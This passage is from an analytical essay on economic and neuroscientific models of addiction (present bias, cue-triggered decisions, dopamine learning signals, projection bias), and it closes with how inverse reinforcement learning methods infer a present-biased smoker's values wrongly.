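They consider the second case more realistic, because most addictive goods have little appeal to an adult who has never used them. Someone who expects the appeal to fade in this way has no reason to think addiction inevitable, so the pessimism effect no longer applies. They conclude that present bias is a plausible source of severe harm only when combined with some naivety. The naive person's unending postponement is an instance of a more general result that O'Donoghue and Rabin derive in *Doing It Now or Later*, which is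 that naive people procrastinate over anything with an immediate cost and a delayed benefit.

Becker and Murphy had suggested that people often become addicted after a divorce or a bereavement, and O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate how much harm such an addiction could do. Suppose that, for one period, grief makes going without the drug painful by an amount of 10, and that the person would otherwise have no desire for it. O'Donoghue and Rabin look for the drug that would harm each kind of person most. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a time-consistent person loses at most 10, because they would not take up a habit that harmed them more than the grief. A sophisticated person loses at most 20. A naive person can lose 110, because they take the drug to get through the bad period and then keep putting off quitting.

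Another of their examples shows that the number of cigarettes smoked can be a poor measure of welfare. The temptation alternates between strong and weak periods. The naive person quits in every weak period and relapses in every strong one, while the sophisticated person doesn't try to quit. The sophisticated person uses more of the drug but is better off, because the naive one repeatedly goes through withdrawal. The four days without smoking in the 30-day record could be four such attempts to quit, each of which made the month worse.

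### Present bias in Becker and Murphy's model

O'Donoghue and Rabin's all-or-nothing choice makes the arithmetic easy but cannot show how smokers adjust the amount they smoke. Gruber and Köszegi kept Becker and Murphy's utility function and changed only the discounting, from exponential to β-δ. The condition for potential addiction becomes

U_cS > β × [δ(1 − d)² / (1 − δ(1 − d)²)] × (−U_SS)

As in Becker and Murphy's condition, extra pleasure is on the left and extra harm on the right. The pleasure comes at once and the harm later, so β shrinks only the harm. Take δ = 0.9 a year, d = 0.1 and U_SS = −0.5. A time-consistent person becomes potentially addicted if U_cS is above 1.35, while a person with the same tastes and a β of 0.5 needs only 0.67. If U_cS is 1, only the present-biased person is prone to addiction. (The proof covers sophisticated people whose β is at least one-half, and Gruber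 and Köszegi say that naive ones behave quite similarly in this setting.)

Present-biased smokers give the future less weight but don't ignore it, so this model predicts the same kind of response to announced taxes as the original time-consistent model. In both, expecting to smoke less later makes smoking less attractive now. Smokers also have a weaker incentive to smoke more while it is still cheap. In the time-consistent model the first effect outweighs the second for any addictive good, but in the present-biased model the good has to be somewhat more addictive for this to hold.

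The two models differ in how quickly the response should fade as the price rise moves further into the future, and in principle an observer could use this to estimate β and δ separately. Gruber and Köszegi could not, because their estimate for all announced increases together was already imprecise, and splitting it by length of notice gave them no estimates they could compare.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think that older data may already favour present bias over time consistency. For a time-consistent smoker with a δ of 0.95 a year, they calculate that a permanent price rise should matter about 20 times as much as a rise lasting one year, because it adds about 20 times as much to the cost of a lifetime's smoking. A naive smoker who always means to quit soon cares only about prices in the near future, so the two rises should matter about equally to them. Becker, Grossman and Murphy estimated in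 1994 that a permanent rise had between 1.17 and 1.35 times the effect of a one-year rise. Time-consistent smokers would have to discount the future at between 56 and 223 per cent a year to produce these figures. Becker and his colleagues concluded that their data were too coarse to measure the discount rate.

The ratio looks like the naive smoker's, but it is weak evidence. It comes from the analysis of yearly sales whose main result reversed when Gruber and Köszegi allowed trends to differ between states. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against making too much of the ratio, because their model of prices is crude.

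### What goes unweighed in a pack of cigarettes

An estimate in dollars can replace the made-up harm of 10. Gruber and Köszegi started from published valuations of a worker's life, which ranged from 3 to 7 million dollars in 1990 prices. They took the midpoint, updated it to 6.4 million, and calculated that an extra year at the end of a smoker's life was worth $99,110. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average. Spread over the cigarettes they smoke, this loss comes to $30.45 a pack, roughly 100 times the usual estimates of what smokers cost other people.

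Gruber and Köszegi then assumed a β of 0.9 and a δ of 1, with a month as the unit of time. A smoker with these preferences counts only nine-tenths of the future harm and so ignores up to about $3 of it per pack. They call the harm that people do to their later selves an internality, by analogy with an externality, which is harm done to others. They also calculated the tax that would correct it, taking the smoker's long-run preferences as the standard, a choice that is open to dispute. The tax ranged from $0.33 to $2.89 a pack, depending on how fast the stock of past smoking fades and how strongly it drives current smoking. It is lower than $3 because a sophisticated smoker already smokes a little less today to be less tempted later. They ruled out the lowest figures, which would have required smoking to adjust to new taxes much more slowly than it did, and settled on a tax of at least a dollar.

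The $3 estimate depends on two inputs. One is β, which Gruber and Köszegi assumed instead of estimating. They chose 0.9 to be cautious, and with a β of 0.5 the unweighed part would be about $15. They also admit that they had no good way of choosing the length of "now", and a month is a long time for a pleasure that lasts a few minutes. The other input is the $30.45, which is probably too low because it counts only early death and leaves out years of coughing and illness. More importantly for a value learner, this figure could not have been inferred from a record of smoking. Gruber and Köszegi had to take a valuation of life from elsewhere and assume that smokers share it.

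### Plans that fail

More direct evidence for present bias is that smokers fail to do what they say they will. Gruber and Köszegi collected figures from American surveys. Fifty-six per cent of high-school seniors who smoked said that they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, about the same as the 72 per cent of those who had expected to continue. Of the 46 million American smokers in 1993, 38 million had tried to quit at some point. The average smoker tried once every eight and a half months, and 54 per cent of serious attempts failed within a week.

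Gruber and Köszegi concede that a time-consistent smoker, like the naive one, might keep trying to quit, either to find out how hard it is or in the hope of hitting a time when it happens to be easy. But they doubt that smokers learn slowly enough, or that their circumstances change enough, to justify an attempt every eight and a half months for years. This seems right about a forty-year-old on a tenth attempt, but it is less convincing about the high-school seniors, who had little experience to learn from. A teenager with no present bias could underestimate how strongly nicotine would change what they want, and O'Donoghue and Rabin mention models in which people become addicted through that mistake. The survey figures are good evidence that young smokers misjudge their future selves, but they don't show what the smokers get wrong.

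The methods people use to quit are harder to explain by learning. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make not smoking less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking less pleasant. A time-consistent smoker might want a nicotine patch but, as with the locked packet, would have no use for a self-control device. Yet smokers bet with friends that they will stop, or announce it so that a relapse will embarrass them, and in one experiment people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Naive smokers would not use self-control devices either, so at least some smokers are partly sophisticated.

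Gruber and Köszegi (2004), in *Tax incidence when individuals are time-inconsistent*, report a study by Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan that compared cigarette taxes with Americans' own reports of their well-being. Higher taxes were associated with greater well-being among smokers but not among other people. This is evidence of present bias, since a present-biased smoker might be grateful for a tax that a rational addict should dislike.

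### How steeply people with addictions discount

If present bias contributes to addiction, people with addictions should tend to discount the future more steeply than others. Psychologists test this with delay-discounting tasks, which offer a choice between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. By varying the sums and delays, the experimenter can estimate each person's discount rate, k. Most of these tasks use imaginary money, but according to *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention*, people respond similarly when the money is real.

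Most studies find the expected difference, but reviewers describe its size differently. *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* summarises two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The earlier, by MacKillop and colleagues, covered 64 studies, 27 of them on substance use. In 74 per cent of those 27, people with a substance use disorder discounted more steeply than the comparison group. The effect was small overall and varied widely between studies. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* cites the same meta-analysis as evidence of large effects in people with a diagnosed disorder. Both descriptions can be right if the difference is large for people with a diagnosed disorder and small for people who use a drug without having one.

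The later meta-analysis, by Amlung and colleagues, also found a small but reliable link, which was stronger in studies that measured how severe a person's problems were than in studies that measured how much and how often they used. This is roughly what present bias would predict. Clinicians count failed attempts to cut down as a symptom of a disorder, so a severity score partly measures broken plans, whereas a heavy smoker who is content to smoke could score high on quantity alone. However, *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* found no significant difference between women with and without a disorder when the choices involved gaining money.

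A difference between groups doesn't show which came first. Steep discounting might lead people into addiction, drug use might make people discount more steeply, or something else, such as poverty, might cause both. Studies that follow people over time modestly support the idea that steep discounting comes first. *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* estimates a 99 per cent probability that people who discounted more steeply at the start would meet more criteria for a substance use disorder a year later, but the effect was close to zero. *Value preference in forensic population*, a review of research on offenders, describes a study of 213 men on parole who already had a substance use disorder. Their discounting at the start did not predict whether they were using drugs about 14 months later.

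Adolescents are the best group for studying whether drug use causes steep discounting, because researchers can measure their discounting before most of them start using drugs. *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and Substance Use in Adolescence* cites some studies in which discounting becomes less steep through the teenage years and others in which it hardly changes, including one that followed people from age 15 to 20. If discounting is stable through the years when people take up smoking, it is unlikely to be mainly a result of smoking. Similarly, individual studies reviewed by Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021) in *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions* found steeper discounting in people with problems such as compulsive gambling, where no drug could have caused it. This evidence is not conclusive, because losing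 money and sleep to gambling might also make a person less patient.

Even if steep discounting leads to addiction, present bias need not be the cause. A person with a δ of 0.5 and no present bias also prefers less money now to more later, and Becker and Murphy predicted that addicts would be impatient in this consistent way. Present bias differs in that the person's preference reverses as the reward comes closer. A hyperbolic curve, which implies such reversals, usually fits people's choices better than an exponential one, for drugs as well as for money. But in most of these tasks people make all their choices in one sitting, so the experimenter learns how they rank rewards at different delays that day, but not whether they later change their minds.

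A value learner also cannot assume that a person's k from a money task applies to cigarettes. In *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking*, smokers and non-smokers alike discounted food more steeply than money. People who were impatient about one kind of reward tended to be impatient about others, so a money task gives a rough idea of who is likely to be present-biased, but not the β to use for cigarettes.

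## Addiction as a response to cues

Most smokers want a cigarette far more at some moments than at others, such as after a meal or outside a bar where friends are smoking. The present-bias models attribute a smoker's change of mind to a cigarette coming close in time, but a cigarette in a coat pocket is equally close all day. Some theories of addiction attribute the change of mind to cues, which are sights, smells or places that a person has come to associate with past use. These theories disagree about whether a cue changes what a person prefers or makes the person act against their preferences.

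### Cues that change what a cigarette is worth

David Laibson, who brought β-δ discounting to individual choices, also developed a theory of the first kind. *A Cue-Theory of Consumption* (Laibson, 2001) starts from psychological experiments in which a cue and a good repeatedly occur together. Eventually the presence of the cue raises the good's marginal utility, which is the extra utility a person gets from consuming more of it. Laibson builds these changing preferences into a model of a rational consumer.

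Suppose a smoker counts the future harm of a cigarette in full, at 5. In a library, where she has never smoked, a cigarette would give her 3 and going without costs her nothing. In her old bar, going without is unpleasant, and a cigarette mostly relieves the discomfort:

| Setting | Smoking, before harm | Smoking, after harm | Abstaining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 3 | −2 | 0 | abstain |
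| Bar | 1 | −4 | −6 | smoke |

The cue has raised her gain from smoking from 3 to 7, so she smokes in the bar, which is the right choice once she is there. She would still have been better off in the library, so she would give up as much as 4 units of enjoyment to avoid the bar. This is an example of what Laibson calls costly cue-management.

If the sight of a cigarette packet is itself a cue, a rational planner has a reason to pay to lock it away, which complicates the argument that she never would. Laibson's model produces commitment as well as sudden spikes in impatience. An observer who did not know about the cue would see that someone could wait at noon but not at six, and might conclude that her discounting had changed.

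A value learner could infer such a person's preferences fairly easily. It would need a separate reward for smoking in each setting, but her choices within each setting would still show what she preferred.

### A mode that ignores preferences

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, assumed instead that cues affect how the brain represents a decision but not the person's underlying preferences. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, built the full model on three premises: addicts' drug use is often a mistake, experience makes a person more sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and addicts understand this weakness and try to manage it.

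At any moment, the person is in one of two modes. In the cold mode, they consider the consequences and choose what they prefer, which may be to use the drug. In the temporary cue-triggered mode, which Bernheim and Rangel call "hot", they always use it, regardless of their preferences, its price or the harm it does.

Whether a person enters the cue-triggered mode depends on luck, on their history of use and on their chosen "lifestyle", such as going to a bar or staying at home. The model represents history by an "addictive state", which works much like Becker and Murphy's consumption stock. Using the drug tends to raise it and abstaining tends to lower it. In a higher state, cues trigger use more often, and the person is less healthy and has less money. More enjoyable lifestyles expose the person to more cues. The least enjoyable and most expensive lifestyle is rehabilitation, which guarantees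 abstinence for as long as it lasts.

Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, simulated a version of the model with 51 addictive states and a life of 2,000 periods of about a week each, or roughly 40 years. Each week of use has a 5 per cent chance of moving the person up one state, so someone who used every week would take about 20 weeks on average to move up once and around 19 years to reach the top.

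The person discounts the future at a fixed rate, so the model has no present bias, and all broken plans come from the cue-triggered mode.

### Avoiding cues and entering rehabilitation

A person who understands their own susceptibility will take it into account when deciding where to spend the evening. Suppose a trip to the bar is worth 2 more than an evening at home, and an unwanted cigarette costs 4, as in the earlier example of present bias. The bar's disadvantage is the added chance of the cue-triggered mode, multiplied by 4:

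| Addictive state | Chance of cue-triggered mode at home | Chance at the bar | Expected extra loss at the bar | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 25% | 0.8 | bar |
| Middle | 20% | 80% | 2.4 | home |
| High | 85% | 95% | 0.4 | bar |

With these made-up chances, the person avoids the bar only in the middle state. In the high state, home is hardly safer than the bar, so staying there would mean missing the company for little benefit. An observer who saw this person return to the bar might think they had stopped minding about smoking, even though they mind as much as before.

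Rehabilitation makes sense in the high state. At home the person expects to lose 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 a day, or 102 over 30 days, and would accept a month of considerable expense and boredom to avoid that. In the low state, a month in rehabilitation would save only 6. Bernheim and Rangel point out that people often check into locked facilities because they expect cravings there and want to be unable to act on them. They also note that some experienced users go through detoxification to lower their tolerance and make the next high stronger, so entering a clinic does not prove that someone wants to stop.

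The present-biased smoker in the earlier example would abstain to avoid any penalty above 1. In the model's cue-triggered mode, the same person would smoke and pay the penalty. A lock would help both kinds of smoker, but once craving had set in, a fine would help only the present-biased one.

Gruber and Köszegi's case for taxing cigarettes depends on smokers responding to the price. If cues instead lead someone to smoke a pack on 26 days a month, whatever the price, a tax of one dollar a pack takes 26 dollars a month from them and prevents none of those cigarettes. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that taxes on addictive goods can do harm even when people consume too much. They put more weight on limiting advertising and on policies that help people control themselves.

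Bernheim and Rangel also offer an alternative to Becker and Murphy's tipping-point explanation of the soldiers who took drugs in Vietnam. Veterans addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the war relapsed much less than other young male addicts of the time. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that this may be because home contained few of the places and routines the veterans associated with the drug. The comparison can't prove this, since men who became addicted in a war zone may have differed in many other ways from men who became addicted at home.

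### The thirty days with cues

A person who never prefers to smoke could also have produced the 30-day record. On about 87 per cent of days, a cue puts them into the cue-triggered mode and they smoke. On the other days they choose freely and abstain. On average they smoke on 26 days in 30, as in the record.

Less extreme versions fit equally well. If h is the daily chance of the cue-triggered mode and q is the chance of smoking in the cold mode, then

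chance of smoking = h + (1 − h) × q

and each of these combinations gives 87 per cent:

| Chance of cue-triggered mode (h) | Chance of smoking in the cold mode (q) | What the person usually prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | to smoke |
| 50% | 73% | to smoke |
| 80% | 33% | to abstain |
| 87% | 0% | always to abstain |

Because h rises with use, a long record might reveal a pattern that separates these people, but a month is too short. At the rate in the simulation, someone who smoked in all four weeks would have less than a one-in-five chance of moving up even one addictive state.

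The record also doesn't show how much the person in the last row minds smoking. Whether the harm from a cigarette was 4 or 400, they would smoke on the same days, because preferences play no part in the cue-triggered mode. In the present-bias model, there is a limit to how large the harm could be, because a harmful enough cigarette would deter even a present-biased smoker.

Recording the cues would help. Pennesi (2020), in *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior*, notes that standard revealed preference goes wrong without them. Someone who chooses one drink when an advertisement is small and another when it is large counts as indifferent, like the person who switched between coffee and tea. Pennesi assumes that an observer can rank cues by intensity θ, as one can rank sounds by loudness, and writes the value of an option as

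value at intensity θ = (1 − φ(θ)) × cold value + φ(θ) × hot value

The weight φ rises from 0 with no cue to 1 at the strongest cue. Suppose smoking is worth 4 less than abstaining by the cold values and 2 more by the hot ones. The person smokes when φ is above 4 / (4 + 2), or two-thirds. By varying the cue and seeing where choices switch, an observer can work out both sets of values and the weight. If φ jumps straight from 0 to 1 at some threshold, the formula behaves much like Bernheim and Rangel's two modes.

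The method still needs care when comparing people. Pennesi gives the example of an advertisement that makes young customers switch drinks, but not older ones. The young need not be more responsive to cues, because both groups may give the hot values the same weight, and the older customers may prefer their usual drink even by those values.

Many of a smoker's cues are hard to measure in practice because they have no obvious scale. Loudness is easy to measure, but the effect of an argument with one's brother is not. Even a complete diary of cues would not settle the dispute with Laibson. If the person smoked on all 26 days with a strong cue and on no other days, the cue might have made smoking worth more to them, or it might have made them smoke against their preferences.

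### Wanting without liking

The case for the second interpretation comes mainly from neuroscience. Researchers once assumed that people take drugs for pleasure and then keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that the brain produces "wanting" and "liking" through separate processes. Liking is the pleasure of an experience. Wanting, which they also call incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour. Wanting depends on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

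The evidence Bernheim and Rangel review includes experiments in which Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys a cue followed a few seconds later by a reward. At first the monkeys' dopamine cells fired when the reward arrived. After some practice they fired at the cue, in proportion to the size of the expected reward, and no longer at the reward. When the experimenters increased the reward, the cells fired at the cue for the amount expected and again at the reward for the difference. The firing is unlikely to be the monkeys' enjoyment of the reward, since it was absent while they enjoyed a reward they expected.

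Other experiments changed the dopamine system and measured wanting and liking separately. Rats make recognisable faces at sweet and sour tastes, and researchers use these expressions to measure liking. Stimulating or suppressing the dopamine system did not change the expressions, and neither did destroying much of it. Yet injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine signals, made rats want a reward more without making them like it more. Rats given dopamine-blocking drugs eventually stopped eating.

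The best-known demonstration of the pull on behaviour dates from 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats return to places where they have received electrical stimulation of this system. Rats given a lever that delivers the stimulation press it 5,000 to 10,000 times in an hour-long session, ignore food, water and mates, and endure painful electric shocks to reach it.

The human evidence is more limited. People who took a dopamine blocker before using amphetamine or nicotine reported as much pleasure as without the blocker. This supports the claim that dopamine does not produce the pleasure, but it relies on self-reports and doesn't show that the blocker changed how much people wanted the drug.

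Berridge and Aldridge connect the distinction to four kinds of utility that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues described in 1997. Predicted utility is how good a person expects an outcome to be, experienced utility is how good it is, and remembered utility is how good it seems afterwards. Decision utility is the weight that an outcome has in the choice. On their account, a cue-triggered craving can raise decision utility without raising the other three. A person could expect no pleasure from a cigarette, get none and remember none, and still smoke it. Behaviour shows decision utility directly, so a value learner that treated choices as a guide to enjoyment would wrongly infer that this person enjoys smoking.

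Bernheim and Rangel attribute the mismatch to a faulty forecast. They describe the dopamine system as a quick, simple mechanism that learns from experience to forecast the near-term pleasure a situation offers. For ordinary goods, the forecast roughly matches the pleasure that follows. Addictive drugs act on the mechanism directly, so it learns to forecast much more pleasure than they give. Slower reasoning can override the forecast but cannot correct it. Someone who acts on such a forecast has made a mistake, because the forecast is wrong.

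The rat experiments show that animals can work for something without enjoying it more, but calling this a mistake also requires a view about what the animal or person is trying to get. Bernheim and Rangel take the goal to be the quality of the experience, and they explicitly deny that the two forecasting systems are rival selves with preferences of their own. Someone who thinks wanting something is itself a preference could accept every experimental result and still deny that the behaviour is a mistake.

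### A learning signal that never dies away

David Redish turned the idea of a faulty forecast into a reinforcement-learning model in 2004. In standard models, an animal learns from a prediction error, the difference between what it gets and what it expected:

error = reward + value of what comes next − value expected

After each experience, the expected value moves part of the way towards the reward received. The difference between the two is the prediction error. As *Dopaminergic Modulation of Synaptic Plasticity, Its Role in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* explains, learning stops when the expected value matches the reward, because the error is then zero. The firing of the dopamine cells that Schultz recorded closely follows this error.

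Redish proposed that an addictive drug adds a burst of dopamine, D, that no expectation can cancel. The prediction error becomes the usual error plus D, and never falls below D. Suppose the reward is worth 10, D is 1, and the expected value starts at 0 and moves by a fifth of the error with each use. Without the drug effect, the expected value levels off at 10. With it, the expected value passes 10 after eleven uses and then rises by 0.2 with each further use. A hundred uses later it is about 30, although the reward is still 10. A value learner that inferred the drug's value from this person's choices would put it at about 30.

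The model predicts that blocking, a standard experimental effect, should fail when the reward is a drug. In a blocking experiment, an animal first learns that a tone predicts a reward. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the same reward. The animal learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the reward and there is no prediction error to learn from. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that this follows from the assumption that all the cues present share a single error. If a drug always produces an error, however, the animal should learn about the light as well.

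Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested Redish's prediction in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine. For several sessions, only one group heard a tone with each injection. Both groups then got the tone and a light with each injection. Afterwards, only the rats without the earlier training would press a lever to turn on the light. The tone had blocked learning about the light, so the cocaine had not produced the error that Redish predicted. Results with nicotine are more mixed. In 2014, Jaffe and colleagues reported no blocking in rats that responded strongly for nicotine.

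More direct measurements fit the model better. According to the review *Disordered gambling*, recordings from animals that give themselves cocaine show dopamine responses to both the cue and the drug, as Redish expected. The review describes the tests in humans as more ambiguous. It also points out that, under the model, only drugs could create addiction, whereas similar learning about cues seems to occur in gambling.

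The cocaine result is strong evidence against the claim that the learning signal never dies away. It is weaker evidence against Bernheim and Rangel's theory, which requires only that the forecast of pleasure be too high. A forecast that settled at three times the true pleasure would still meet that condition.

Drugs could also distort learning from losses. *A neuronal mechanism underlying decision-making deficits during hyperdopaminergic states*, an animal study from 2018, fitted a model with separate learning rates for wins and losses. Cocaine and amphetamine strongly reduced learning from losses, but they did not change learning from wins or make the animals' choices more random. A learner that explained the animals' poor decisions by lowering choice precision would therefore have misidentified the cause. The study measured animals under the influence of the drugs, so it is less informative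 about what happens between doses.

In *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, Keramati and Gutkin (2012) examine why addicts in controlled experiments work for drugs that they say they value little. They model decisions as a hierarchy, with abstract plans at the top and habits at the bottom. The longer *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* explains that the upper levels learn faster and help to train the ones below. The drug distorts the training signal on its way down, so a bias towards the drug gradually builds up in the habits.

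For example, suppose the top level values drug use at −4 and the distortion adds 2 at each step down. Three levels below the top, the value is +2. The person can then sincerely judge that the drug is bad for them and still habitually take it, without ever having changed their mind.

### Misjudging future cravings

Bernheim and Rangel assume that addicts understand their susceptibility to cues. People who are calm may find it hard to imagine craving, and the reverse. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave the name projection bias to the tendency to predict future tastes as if they will resemble present ones. In their 2003 formulation, a person's prediction lies between the truth and the present:

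predicted value = (1 − w) × value in the future state + w × value in the present state

A w of 0 is perfect foresight, and a w of 1 means that the person cannot imagine feeling any different.

Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker an enjoyment of 8 when craving and 2 when calm, and its harm is 5. With a w of 0.5, the calm smoker predicts that a cigarette during tomorrow's craving will give 5, which equals the harm, so they expect to be indifferent. The enjoyment will actually exceed the harm by 3, and they will smoke. While craving, the smoker makes the opposite error. They predict that a cigarette on a calm day next week will give 5, when it will give 2, and so may buy more cigarettes than they will want.

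In 2008, Michael Sayette and colleagues asked smokers to predict how much they would value smoking at a later session, when they would be craving. Those who were not craving when they made the prediction underestimated how much they would value it, but those who were craving did not.

Projection bias resembles naivety about present bias, since both make people too confident of quitting, but with projection bias the mistake depends on how the person feels when making the plan. Decisions made in advance are therefore an imperfect guide to what a smoker really wants. If someone who craves a cigarette now buys a carton for next week, the purchase partly reflects today's craving.

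Loewenstein has argued that people must misunderstand themselves in some such way for addiction-like behaviour to arise. Bernheim and Rangel disagree, because in their model a person who correctly predicts every relapse can still become addicted. That person may decide that a first use is worth the risk, or be unlucky in the cues they encounter. Some smokers pay for commitment and others repeatedly overestimate their chances of quitting, so there are probably both people who foresee their relapses and people who don't.

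### Compulsion or choice

The obvious objection to a mode in which people always smoke is that people with no choice could not respond to prices, yet smokers do. The pregnant women in Gruber and Köszegi's study responded to a tax rise even before it took effect.

Bernheim and Rangel accept the evidence and use it to support their premise that addicts look ahead. In their model, prices can affect decisions in the cold mode, including whether to start, whether to go to the bar and whether to smoke on a day without a strong cue. The smoker from the earlier table is in the cue-triggered mode on 80 per cent of days and smokes on a third of the others, so a price rise that stopped every voluntary cigarette would cut this person's smoking by only about 8 per cent. But Dragone and Raggi's long-run estimate for a permanent 10 per cent price rise was a fall of only 5.9 per cent, which could come from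 a population in which cues trigger most of the cigarettes.

A much larger response would be harder to explain. If paying this smoker to abstain stopped them smoking on half of their 30 days, the payment must have worked on some days when a cue would otherwise have made them smoke. Some clinics do pay people for drug-free tests, with modest success on average. Disulfiram, a medicine that makes people ill if they drink alcohol, similarly reduces relapses by attaching a penalty to drinking. The literal version of the cue-triggered mode implies that a penalty should be useless. Its defenders could answer that the prospect of being ill weakens the impulse itself, or helps reasoning to override it. This is reasonable, but it replaces a switch between two modes with a pull that varies in strength, as in Pennesi's formula.

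In 2000, according to Bernheim and Rangel, 70 per cent of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent went at least one day without smoking in an attempt to do so, but only 4.7 per cent abstained for more than three months. These figures don't fit the view that smoking is a reflex, since far fewer people should then have got through the first day, when withdrawal is bad. Nor do they fit the view that smoking is a free choice by people who want to stop, since far more should then have lasted more than three months.

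Part of the disagreement is over what "compulsion" means. Bernheim and Rangel quote the case of a heroin addict who, overcome by craving, rushed out of his house to find heroin, knowing that it was "a disastrous course of action for him". Finding heroin takes planning, money and conversation, so he was not acting by reflex. He was competently pursuing a goal that he rejected. Pickard (2024), a philosopher's study of craving, compares drug cravings with ordinary ones. People suppose that drug cravings force addicts to act, but nobody supposes this of desires for food or company, even though these can also be strong enough to make people break a resolution and risk regretting it.

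Comparisons between animals and humans also count against treating all drug use as compulsive. Rats with unlimited cocaine will take it until they die, while severely addicted people sometimes resist for long periods. Bernheim and Rangel attribute the difference to human reasoning, which can override the forecast of pleasure that cues trigger. They also cite an estimate that only 15 to 16 per cent of people who try cocaine become addicted within ten years. They argue that drug use is sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake, even in the same person.

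Many addicts eventually stop without treatment, which the 2004 model does not explicitly explain. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* extends it with a process that weighs past experience and the expected consequences of further use. As the person gets older, this process reduces what they get from the drug and strengthens their control over the impulse. The extended model can produce recovery, but it does so by making the impulse depend on consequences, which the original cue-triggered mode ruled out.

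## How noise-based learners come to endorse the addiction

Most programs that infer a reward function from behaviour use none of these accounts of addiction. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three usual choice rules: perfectly optimal choice, the Boltzmann rule, and the closely related maximum causal entropy rule. Each describes a person who pursues reward consistently, with at most some randomness.

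Suppose the present-biased smoker from the earlier example (enjoyment 6, later harm 10, β of 0.5, α of 2) produced the 30-day record. To this person, a cigarette looks worth +1 in the morning but is worth −4 over the long run. A noise-based learner given this record estimates that a cigarette is worth about +1.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir treated IRL as a problem in probability. Their method, Bayesian IRL, starts from a prior, which gives each candidate reward function a probability before the learner has seen any behaviour. The Boltzmann rule then supplies the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward function would have behaved as the record shows. Multiplying the two and rescaling, so that the results add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate in light of the record:

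posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

For the 30-day record the reward function can be a single number v, the value of smoking minus the value of abstaining. If p is the chance of smoking that the Boltzmann rule assigns to v, the likelihood of 26 days of smoking and 4 of abstinence is p²⁶ × (1 − p)⁴. The table starts with five candidates, each with a prior probability of 20 per cent, and assumes that the learner knows α is 2:

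| Candidate v | Chance of smoking each morning | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.03% | about 1 in 10⁸⁵ |
| −1 | 12% | about 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 0 | 50% | 0.01% |
| +1 | 88% | 99.1% |
| +2 | 98% | 0.9% |

The long-run value, −4, was on the list with the same prior as the others, and the learner has all but ruled it out.

Real problems have too many candidate reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's program takes a random walk through them. At each step it proposes a small change to the reward function and accepts the change if it raises the posterior, and sometimes even if it doesn't. Over a long walk, the share of steps it spends near each candidate approximates the candidate's posterior probability.

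Rawat and Rust point out that Bayesian IRL treats randomness as error. The person in the model values each action as if all their later choices will be perfect, and then sometimes takes the wrong action. Rawat and Rust also report that the older method of Ng and Russell, which looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a wide margin, implicitly assumes a prior. The method gives the most probable reward under that prior, which favours reward functions that are zero nearly everywhere.

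### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Brian Ziebart and colleagues published the other widely used method in 2008 and refined it in 2010. It works with features, which are countable results of behaviour, such as the miles of motorway in a taxi journey. Many patterns of behaviour would produce the same totals as the record. The method picks the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of randomness, because choosing a less random pattern would mean assuming something that isn't in the record. Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi routes in Pittsburgh. According to Rawat and Rust, it correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the journeys held back for testing.

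The pattern with the greatest entropy follows a softmax rule, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. To find the weights, the algorithm repeats three steps. First, it works backwards from the future to find how someone with the current weights would behave. It then works forwards to find the average feature totals this behaviour would produce. Finally, it raises the weight of any feature whose total is too low and lowers it where the total is too high.

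The only feature in the 30-day record is a cigarette, and its total is 26. With a weight of 0, the model predicts smoking on 15 days, which is 11 too few. If each update adds 0.05 times the shortfall, the weight rises to 0.55. At that weight, with α still at 2, the model predicts 22.5 days, so the weight rises to 0.72, then to 0.81, and settles at 0.94, where the model predicts 26 days.

Rawat and Rust explain that the weights found in this way are also the ones that make the record most probable. Both algorithms therefore centre on the same number for the smoker, because no morning's choice in the example affects later ones. When choices do affect later choices, the algorithms differ slightly. The person in Ramachandran and Amir's model expects to choose perfectly tomorrow, while the person in Ziebart's expects to go on varying. Neither person expects to do in the morning what they decided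 against the evening before.

### Where half of the harm goes

At the moment of smoking, the present-biased person compares the enjoyment u with β times the later harm h. The learner assumes that the person compares u with the whole of the harm, and looks for the harm ĥ that would explain the choices. The two descriptions give the same behaviour when

u − ĥ = u − βh, which means ĥ = βh

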